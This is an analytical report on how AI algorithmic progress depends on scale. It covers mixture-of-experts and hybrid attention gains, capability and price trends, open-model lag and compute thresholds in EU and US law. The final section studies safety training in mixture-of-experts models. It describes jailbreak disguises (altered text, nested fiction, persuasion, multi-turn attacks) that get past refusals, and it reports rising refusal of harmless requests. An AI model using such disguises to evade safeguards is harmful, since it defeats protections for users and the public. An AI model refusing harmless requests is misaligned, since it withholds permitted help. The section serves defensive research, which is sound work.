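The experiments stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP for LSTMs, about a hundred million times less than the 10²⁵ of a large recent training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis published in August 2026, puts the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. These two figures are enough for a rough extrapolation:

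1. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, the gain grew by 28/6 ≈ 4.7. The exponent is log₁₀(4.7)/2 ≈ 0.334.
2. From 10¹⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP, compute grows by another factor of 10⁸, so the gain becomes 28 × 10^(8 × 0.334) ≈ 13,000.

An LSTM would then need about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10²⁵.

If the true exponent were 25% lower, the result would be about 2,800; if 25% higher, it would be about 60,000. Other published figures for the same comparison differ by this much. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives gains of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which imply an exponent of 0.42 and a gain of about 93,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The curves in the revised paper imply an exponent of 0.39 and a gain of about 47,000.

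Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar check on their total. They kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction. The estimate for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. That finding is therefore more reliable than the total itself.

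The fits are very close, so the main risk is that the experiments don't represent large models. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better tuning could raise the LSTM's exponent and reduce the gap. On the other hand, a transformer can make little use of its access to distant text in sequences of 128 tokens, so longer sequences might widen the gap. One of the lines might also bend above 10¹⁷ FLOP. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and would like to see the experiment repeated at larger scales.

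### The dispute over mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts. Their factor of 2 is an approximate upper limit based on earlier comparisons, and they treat it as the same at every scale. Two studies that fitted scaling laws found larger gains that increase with compute.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. They estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this multiple exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and predict a multiple of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts. The table gives values for other compute budgets, calculated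 from their fitted formula.

| Training compute | Gundlach and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 | about 4.5 | 20 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2 | about 7 | between 20 and 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 | about 14 | over 40 |

The two scaling studies' estimates of the gain from mixture of experts differ by a factor of four at 10²⁰ FLOP, but in both the gain grows slowly with compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about 26% in Tian's formula and by about 15% on average in Krajewski's results. The same increase more than doubles the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. On these figures, mixture of experts mostly shifts the scaling law and steepens it only slightly.

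Tian and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. They adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, while Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout, which could have put one design at a disadvantage. Their basic model also activated one expert in 32, compared with one in 64 in the earlier study, and sparser models showed larger gains. Finally, the two teams defined expert size differently.

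The amount of training data matters even more. In 2022 Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage over dense models at very large sizes, but they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts models need more data before they perform well, so if the dataset stays fixed as models grow, both kinds end up undertrained and the dense models eventually perform better. When the dataset grows with the compute budget, the advantage of mixture of experts grows too.

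The same problem may explain why many earlier comparisons found only about a 2x gain. In the LessWrong discussion *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one commenter points to a January 2025 study that trained each design on its optimal amount of data. In the commenter's reading, the gain is about 3x when a model activates one in eight of its parameters and about 6x when it activates one in 32. These gains require three and six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively, as a dense model needs, so a developer running out of good text would gain less.

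Tian and colleagues also tested their prediction directly. They trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, each on a trillion tokens. Their losses were within 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 across a large set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense one. This supports a compute-equivalent gain of about 7 at roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, far above the scale of the fitted experiments. But on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the sparse model scored only 35.7, against 48.0 for the dense model. This fits the earlier evidence that sparse models do worse at reasoning than their loss suggests, and shows that a single compute-equivalent gain can hide large differences between abilities.

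For current designs with many small experts, a constant gain of 2 is probably too low, and a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP has the best direct support. It is less certain whether the slope changes at all. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, derives conditions under which extra experts mainly change the scaling law's constants and leave its exponents unchanged. All these estimates count only arithmetic and exclude storing the inactive experts and moving data between chips.

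### Hybrids and sparse attention

The strongest evidence on linear attention comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models and training data. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (Ai2, 2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with linear recurrent layers. According to its technical report, *Olmo Hybrid*, the model is largely comparable to the earlier Olmo 3 7B but uses Gated DeltaNet layers in place of the sliding-window layers. Ai2's March newsletter (2026) reports that the hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with 49% fewer tokens. Because the two models are about the same size, this is a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 2 on this test.

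In controlled scaling experiments, the technical report also finds that hybrids scale significantly more efficiently than transformers. According to Intelligibberish's *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), an article on a technology site, Ai2's experiments imply an advantage of about 1.3 times at a billion parameters, rising to 1.9 times at 70 billion. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, that range covers a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute. The advantage would then grow by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, even more slowly than for mixture of experts.

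A growing advantage doesn't necessarily mean a steeper scaling law. Many scaling laws have separate terms for model size and data, each with its own exponent. A hybrid that gets more out of each parameter can save a growing share of training tokens as models get larger, even if neither exponent changes. The 70-billion-parameter figure is also a projection to ten times the size of the released model.

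Ai2's explanation is that hybrids can express some computations that neither transformers nor purely recurrent models can, and that this should make pretraining more efficient. This need not conflict with the LSTM's poor exponent, even though LSTMs and Gated DeltaNet are both recurrent, because Olmo Hybrid keeps its full-attention layers and replaces only layers that attended within a fixed window.

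The evidence on sparse attention provides little information on the slope of scaling laws. In their comparisons, MiniMax and Kubicek and colleagues each measured loss and benchmark scores at a single main model size and did not fit a scaling law. Any gain in pretraining efficiency is also likely to be small while most training uses short sequences. A law that relates loss to training compute does not measure savings during inference.

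Small experiments can also underestimate a design. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design whose gain grows with scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. Other gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but became counterproductive with enough compute.

### Rival estimates of the pace

Estimates of overall algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places many benchmarks on one scale and finds faster progress than earlier work, though the results are broadly consistent. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and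 hardware* surveys such figures and finds that most estimates at fixed performance fall between 2.5 and 3.5, but its author's best guess is 6.3.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one of the highest estimates. It tracks the least training compute used to reach each level on an index of benchmarks. Developers catching up to an existing level can train on the outputs of stronger models, which the first developer to reach that level cannot do. The estimate is therefore more relevant to how quickly others can copy a dangerous capability than to how quickly the frontier advances.

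| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Identified pretraining improvements, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | All pretraining improvements over the same period | 2.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models | 3 |
| *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* | The author's overall judgement | 6.3 |
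| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, including data and post-training | 10 |
| MIRI | Catching up to a level already reached | 60 |

Ho, who led the 2024 study, now gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the earlier method wrongly treated all laboratories as equally advanced at any given time, which could have made its estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high. He also thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In his view, data explains the past year's gains better than scale-dependent designs do, because capabilities improved while training compute grew little.

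*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further and calls the eight-month doubling time mostly an artefact. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. One example is nanochat, a small model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. The essay attributes a factor of 6 of this 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to engineering. These factors are rough guesses, chosen to show that the total is plausible.

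The same essay puts techniques that made long contexts practical, such as attention heads that share keys and values, in a separate category. It describes them as very important but has no way to express their value as a gain in training efficiency. The same difficulty applies to most efficient attention designs in use today.

The table helps show how large a design's measured gain is. A twofold gain, like Olmo Hybrid's, equals about eight months of progress at a rate of 2.8-fold a year, under four months at 10-fold, and two months at 60-fold.

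### Progress at fixed compute

Forethought examines what scale dependence means for policy. Using Gundlach's original projections, it estimates a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it actually did, but only a 155-fold gain if compute stays fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months.

Even at the slower rate, most of the progress came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Extending the figures above to 10¹⁸ FLOP gives the transformer a gain of about 60 over the LSTM. That leaves a factor of roughly 2.6 for everything else, which corresponds to a doubling time of nearly six years.

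This matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. One draft international agreement sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so they also propose restrictions on algorithmic research. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap could achieve what initially took 243 times as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, the figure would be about 25 times. Forethought concludes that a cap would remain more effective than its supporters expected and that the case for restricting research is weaker.

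That conclusion depends on progress in pretraining algorithms. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is probably scale-dependent too, because a model that almost never succeeds produces few successes to reinforce. Nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Better training data might also keep improving models under a compute cap. The 13-month figure comes from a scale of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed limit.

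The opposite policy, allowing larger training runs while trying to slow algorithmic research, looks less promising if gains depend on scale, because such gains get easier to notice as compute grows. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss it.

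Scale dependence also matters to the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly improve their successors without more computing hardware. Models of this process use a parameter r, defined so that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates. Estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

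Gundlach's results are usually taken to suggest that an explosion is less likely. If much past progress came from larger training runs, earlier estimates overstated researchers' contribution, and r is lower than it seemed. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives this argument considerable weight, though his higher estimate of the overall pace of progress pushes r back up. On balance, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he does not rule it out.

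Forethought also makes a case for the opposite conclusion. If different algorithms become useful at different scales, slow progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of what automated researchers might find at 10²⁷, where few people have had enough compute to experiment. Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed in the same way. One expected software progress to stall without new hardware, while another pointed out that two changes had produced nearly all the gains and nobody could know what a third would do.

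Measurements support the argument for slower progress, although they come from small models. The argument for faster progress rests mainly on how little anyone knows about larger scales, which is a better reason to widen a forecast than to raise its central estimate. Experiments that compare new designs across several orders of magnitude, closer to the frontier, would help settle the question, but they would need far more computation than the final runs by Gundlach and colleagues, which took three days on eight older graphics processors.

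## What released models show about capability, price and compute

Released models provide evidence at the largest scales, but without the training controls used in the experiments above. If efficient attention had changed the pace of progress, the indicators that forecasters follow might show a break around the time it spread. A convenient dividing line is September 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, its first model with sparse attention. By the summer of 2026, MiniMax and Moonshot had also released large models with sparse or linear attention.

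### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to get around this. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. It estimates these numbers for all models and benchmarks together, and requires at least four benchmark results per model. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The underlying method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

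Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores have meaning. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Growth in the index did speed up, but too early for sparse attention to explain it. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. The later analysis cited in the first section dates the faster growth, at 14 points a year, from September 2024, a year before V3.2-Exp was released.

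Epoch AI's scores for record-setting models show no clear second break in the rate of improvement. They rise from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. The second rate depends on the choice of endpoints, however, and is about 18 points a year if the period starts with GPT-5 Pro, two months after GPT-5.

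Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Extending the line fitted to data from September gives a frontier score of 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. One model at the edge of the interval is weak evidence of a faster trend. The two scores are also not strictly comparable, because the index's statistical method changed on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

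### Task time horizons

METR estimates an agent's 50% horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take humans, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The estimate is precise only if the agent fails a good number of the tasks.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth in models' time horizons from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. After GPT-5, the horizon was doubling about every eight months if the true value is 5 hours, or about every six weeks if it is 66 hours. With a range this wide, a break in the trend after September 2025 could easily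 go unnoticed.

Changing the tasks also changes the estimated trend. METR (2026) revised its task suite in January and, using much the same models, re-estimated the horizon's doubling time since 2023 at 131 days instead of 165. At that rate, the horizon would grow almost sevenfold a year instead of about 4.6-fold.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

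This difference between tasks suggests that training is the main cause of recent gains. Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. There is no obvious reason why more efficient attention would help more with these tasks than with others, except that it makes long reinforcement learning runs more practical.

### The price of a fixed score

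The third indicator is the lowest price of reaching a given score. Roodman and Bye used benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman's 13-fold annual decline is an average since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the earlier part of Epoch AI's five-year price curve relies on extrapolation and outside research.

The decline is also uneven. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish article on the report, costs initially fell 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year), but two years later they fell only 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year). On some tests the cost fell steadily, while on others it stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly. A sudden drop after September 2025 would therefore not be unusual enough to suggest a new architecture.

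*The Price of Progress* finds a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, but reports that much of the progress at the frontier depended on models that cost more to run. Better hardware explains only a small part of the fall in price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of almost 9 for everything else, including smaller models, better training, better software, lower profit margins and new architectures.

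Sparse attention can account for little of that factor on these benchmarks, because the questions are short. If the dense model from the first section wrote 16,000 tokens of reasoning per question, attention would add about 19% to the rest of the compute, so eliminating that compute would save 16% of the total. At the average rate of decline, that equals less than a month of progress. A smaller KV cache might save more, since it lets each chip serve more users, but the largest savings come at context lengths that the price index hardly covers. Mixture of experts, by contrast, reduces compute at every length.

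### Why the record cannot isolate architecture

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to date and explain the 2024 break in the capability trend. It fitted straight lines, curves and lines with breaks to early data, then tested how well each predicted the performance of later models. On three of four measures, the best description was two separate lines, with the one for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the one for other models. No single cause of this clear break can be identified because, within a few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and began training models to write out their reasoning.

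The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted such conditions, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

Attributing anything to sparse attention is even harder. DeepSeek-V4 introduced a new attention mechanism together with new connections between layers, a new optimiser, more training data and a different post-training method. Leading US laboratories do not publish their designs, so outsiders don't know which frontier models use sparse attention or when they adopted it. Anthropic or OpenAI could have done so long before September 2025, which would make that date the wrong dividing line.

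The effect might also be too small to detect. Frontier training compute grows roughly 5-fold a year, and Anson Ho's best guess is that better algorithms and data add another 10-fold. If this 50-fold growth in effective compute produces 14 ECI points a year, a one-off doubling of efficiency would add roughly 2.5 points. The 90% interval for a single frontier model's ECI score usually extends at least that far in each direction, so only a much larger gain, or one that kept growing, would stand out.

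A few releases come closer to isolating the effect of training. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same architecture as V3, and R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI less than a month after V3 scored 133.1. An update to V4-Pro raised its score from 149.2 in April 2026 to 155.2 in August. If the update kept the same architecture, as the name suggests, the gain of about 6 points came from further training alone. MiniMax's change of attention mechanism had a much less visible effect. M2.7, from the company's full-attention series, scored 146.0, and M3, with MSA, scored 147.8. Each score lies within the other's 90% interval, and the models also differ in their training data.

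### What efficiency bought for open-weight models

The clearest result is that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now commonly accept contexts as long as a million tokens. The Decoder's *MiniMax M3* reports that, at this length, M3 uses a twentieth of its predecessor's compute per token, processes prompts more than 9 times faster and generates text more than 15 times faster.

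MiniMax's demonstrations show how developers use the longer contexts. In one, M3 worked for nearly 12 hours to reproduce a research paper without human help. In another, it worked for about 24 hours to speed up a matrix multiplication program, raising the program's use of the chip's capacity from 7.6% to 71.3%. M3 found its best solution on the 145th attempt, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well in far fewer attempts. Low-priced long contexts can help a less able model compensate by making more attempts, at least when a script can score each one.

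A model with a million-token window may not use all of it well. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests. But Mozilla, which advocates open models, found in July 2026 that closed models still led in long-context retrieval, reasoning and complex agent tasks, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

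Open-weight models are also much cheaper to use. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) reports that V4-Pro costs four cents per task on certain benchmarks, less than a twentieth as much as GPT-5.5 and less than a fortieth as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Opus 4.8, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. These prices reflect competition, profit margins and model size as well as production costs, so they can't measure how much the architecture saved.

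A model that is cheap to use through a company's servers can still require a lot of hardware to run privately. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 accelerators. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Mixture of experts contributes to this problem because it reduces arithmetic but not storage.

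### The gap to the frontier

In April 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* estimated that V4-Pro was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, based on reasoning benchmarks where V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The ECI allows a similar comparison across many benchmarks. For each open model, the table gives the time since the first closed model with at least the same score.

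| Open-weight model | Attention | Release | ECI | First closed model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Full | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sparse | September 2025 | 145.0 | o3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Sparse and compressed | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 9 |
| MiniMax M3 | Sparse | June 2026 | 147.8 | GPT-5 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Linear hybrid | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 |

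By this measure V4-Pro was nearly nine months behind, well outside DeepSeek's range. Given the uncertainty in its score, the gap could be anywhere from about five to ten months, so the two estimates overlap slightly. M3 shows how the choice of tests can make a model look better. It came close to Claude Opus 4.7 on MiniMax's selection of coding and agent benchmarks, but it scores 8 points lower on the ECI.

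The model with the smallest lag used full attention, and the other models' lags show no steady trend. Efficient attention gave open models long contexts and lower costs, but there is no sign in these data that it moved them closer to the frontier.

Other estimates give a shorter gap. Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months. The latest estimate is from Raschka, who tracked open models on a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index until December 2026. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of that work, gives a typical lag of two to six months at release. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for its successor, K3.1 Pro. By 3 December, no open model had overtaken K3.1 Pro, and the closed model that K3.1 Pro had matched was 93 days old.

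All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. The figures also measure the distance only to public models, and laboratories keep some stronger models internal.

### Counting the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Efficient designs have a more direct effect on training compute, the measure that regulators use. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. With the model's 49 billion active parameters, the standard rule gives:

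6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A dense model of the same total size, trained on the same data, would need:

6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first figure is an estimate that leaves out attention and post-training, and 3% is a very small margin for those omissions.

The figures for compute per entry in the section on how the designs work give a rough estimate of the compute attention uses. A token in a 64,000-token sequence has about 32,000 tokens before it on average, so the indexers use about 4 billion FLOP per token and attention about 12 billion, compared with 98 billion for the weights. If most of pretraining used sequences of that length, the indexers and attention together would raise the total by about 16%, to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, they would still add about 6%, enough to reach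 the threshold.

Post-training adds more compute. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate them. V4-Pro therefore probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, although the usual formula puts it 3% below. A trillion tokens of further training would close that gap even without counting attention.

Judging how much capability the compute produced requires knowing how much compute a dense model would need to perform equally well. Neither of the two headline figures shows this, and the estimates in the previous section of the gain from mixture of experts differ widely.

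| What the figure represents | FLOP | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Active parameters and attention, mostly at 64,000 tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Equally good dense model, with a gain of 2 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Equally good dense model, with a gain of 14 (Tian and colleagues) | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
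| Dense model with all 1.6 trillion parameters | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

### What the laws count

The EU AI Act counts the cumulative computation used for training. Its recitals include pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so the computation for DeepSeek's specialist models would probably count. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates accurate to within 30%. A 30% margin around the simple estimate for V4-Pro runs from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the threshold.

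Under the Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They also lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

A model that exceeds the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. It can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware.

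US state laws set a higher compute threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. That total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same compute threshold. V4-Pro's pretraining took about a tenth of that amount, whereas a dense model of the same size would have taken three times the threshold.

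These laws count only the operations that the hardware performs, so inactive experts don't count. This is a sensible way to measure computation, but it lets a developer store many more parameters without moving closer to the threshold. A developer can also improve a model while staying below the threshold by training it on more data. MiniMax says its reworked data pipeline for M3 can supply on the order of 100 trillion tokens. A model with M2's 9.8 billion active parameters could train on all of them using 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding attention.

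### Should regulators keep compute thresholds?

The main argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before training starts, because a developer already knows roughly how much compute a run will take, whereas capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score, and a threshold spares small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, not as a measure of risk in itself.

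Scale still matters at the frontier. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so it is moving further above any fixed threshold. If many algorithmic gains appear only in large runs, as Forethought argues, a model trained with little compute also misses some of the benefit of new algorithms.

Sara Hooker argued against the thresholds in the same year, saying that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Models released since then support her claim that it changes quickly. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the dense Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, well over the EU threshold, and it scores 129 on the ECI. V4-Flash activates 13 billion parameters, and its pretraining on 32 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the simple formula. Its July 2026 update scores 154, which no public model had reached before December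 2025. Even if post-training and attention doubled V4-Flash's total, it would have used half the threshold amount and less than a seventh of Llama's compute.

Mixture of experts explains only part of that difference, since better data and reinforcement learning also contribute. The cause matters less to a regulator than the result, which is that a fixed threshold can cover an old, now unremarkable model and miss a much more capable new one.

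Training compute also doesn't account for capability gained at inference. OpenAI's Pro models, which spend more compute on each answer, score 2 to 3 ECI points above the standard versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a gain equal to roughly 6 to 11 weeks of progress at the current pace. The hardware available for inference is expanding quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

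Inference can eventually use more compute than training. By the estimates above, a V4-Pro agent that fills a million-token context would use about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Fifty million such runs, or 50 by each of a million copies, would match the compute used to train the model. Efficient attention reduces the compute each run needs, so a limit on inference compute would also need regular revision. It would be harder to enforce than a limit on training compute, because inference happens after release and, for open-weight models, on other people's hardware.

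The evidence favours keeping the thresholds as an early filter, but not assuming that a model below them is safe. The EU can already designate models below its threshold. California's law has no equivalent power for a model like V4-Flash, however well it performs, because it defines frontier models solely by training compute.

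## Tests of refusals and instruction-following in sparse models

Training compute and benchmark scores indicate what a model can do, but not whether it will refuse a harmful request or follow its operator's rules. Developers teach refusals mainly in post-training, and operators usually put their rules in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's messages. Efficient designs could weaken both refusals and rule-following. In a mixture-of-experts model, safety training may correct only some of the experts, and a model that drops or merges old tokens may lose rules in the system prompt.

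### A shortcut in safety training

In a dense model, every token passes through the same weights, so safety training has to change those weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, training can also reduce the penalty for a harmful answer by changing the router, so that similar requests go to experts that already refuse. The experts that produced the harmful answer then stay unchanged, and a request with unusual wording may reach them again.

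Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested for this shortcut in OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer. They first trained all its parameters so that it would refuse harmful requests disguised in three ways. Then they made the trained model process each prompt with the same experts as the original model. They ran the same test on RASA, their own training method. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses.

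| Disguise | Original model | Full training | Full training, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested fiction | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Restoring the old routing removed between half and three quarters of the improvement from full training. The rest remained, so full training had also corrected some experts.

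RASA separates the two kinds of correction:

1. It pairs each harmful request that the model refuses with a disguised version that the model answers.
2. It counts how often each expert is active on the two versions and selects those with the largest excess on the disguised one, about 10–15% of the experts in each layer.
3. It freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse.
4. It freezes the experts and trains the router to treat the disguised version like the plain one. The whole cycle runs three times.

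After training on all three disguises, OLMoE gave harmless responses to 98–100% of test prompts and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 100%, up from 4–9% for the original Qwen model. Mixtral-8x7B reached at least 97%. Scores on general benchmarks did not drop much. However, refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 5% to 24% in Qwen and from 17% to 24% in OLMoE. With full training, Qwen refused 50–97% of these requests.

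The near-perfect scores are for disguises used in RASA's training. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen only on persuasion, it gave harmless responses to 0% and 6% of attempts using the other two kinds of disguise. About half of adaptive attempts spread over several turns succeeded against OLMoE, even with a version of RASA built for conversations.

The routing test also favours RASA somewhat. RASA keeps the routing close to the original, so restoring the original routing changes the model less. In the fully trained model, routing had shifted five to nine times as much, and part of the drop after full training may come from sending tokens to experts that had adapted to different tokens. The shortcut is probably real, since it also appeared in Mixtral, but its size is uncertain. Nobody has run the test on a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If refusals in such models depend on routing,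 they could also vary with the software that runs the model, as routing did in DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Whether routing reveals where refusal happens

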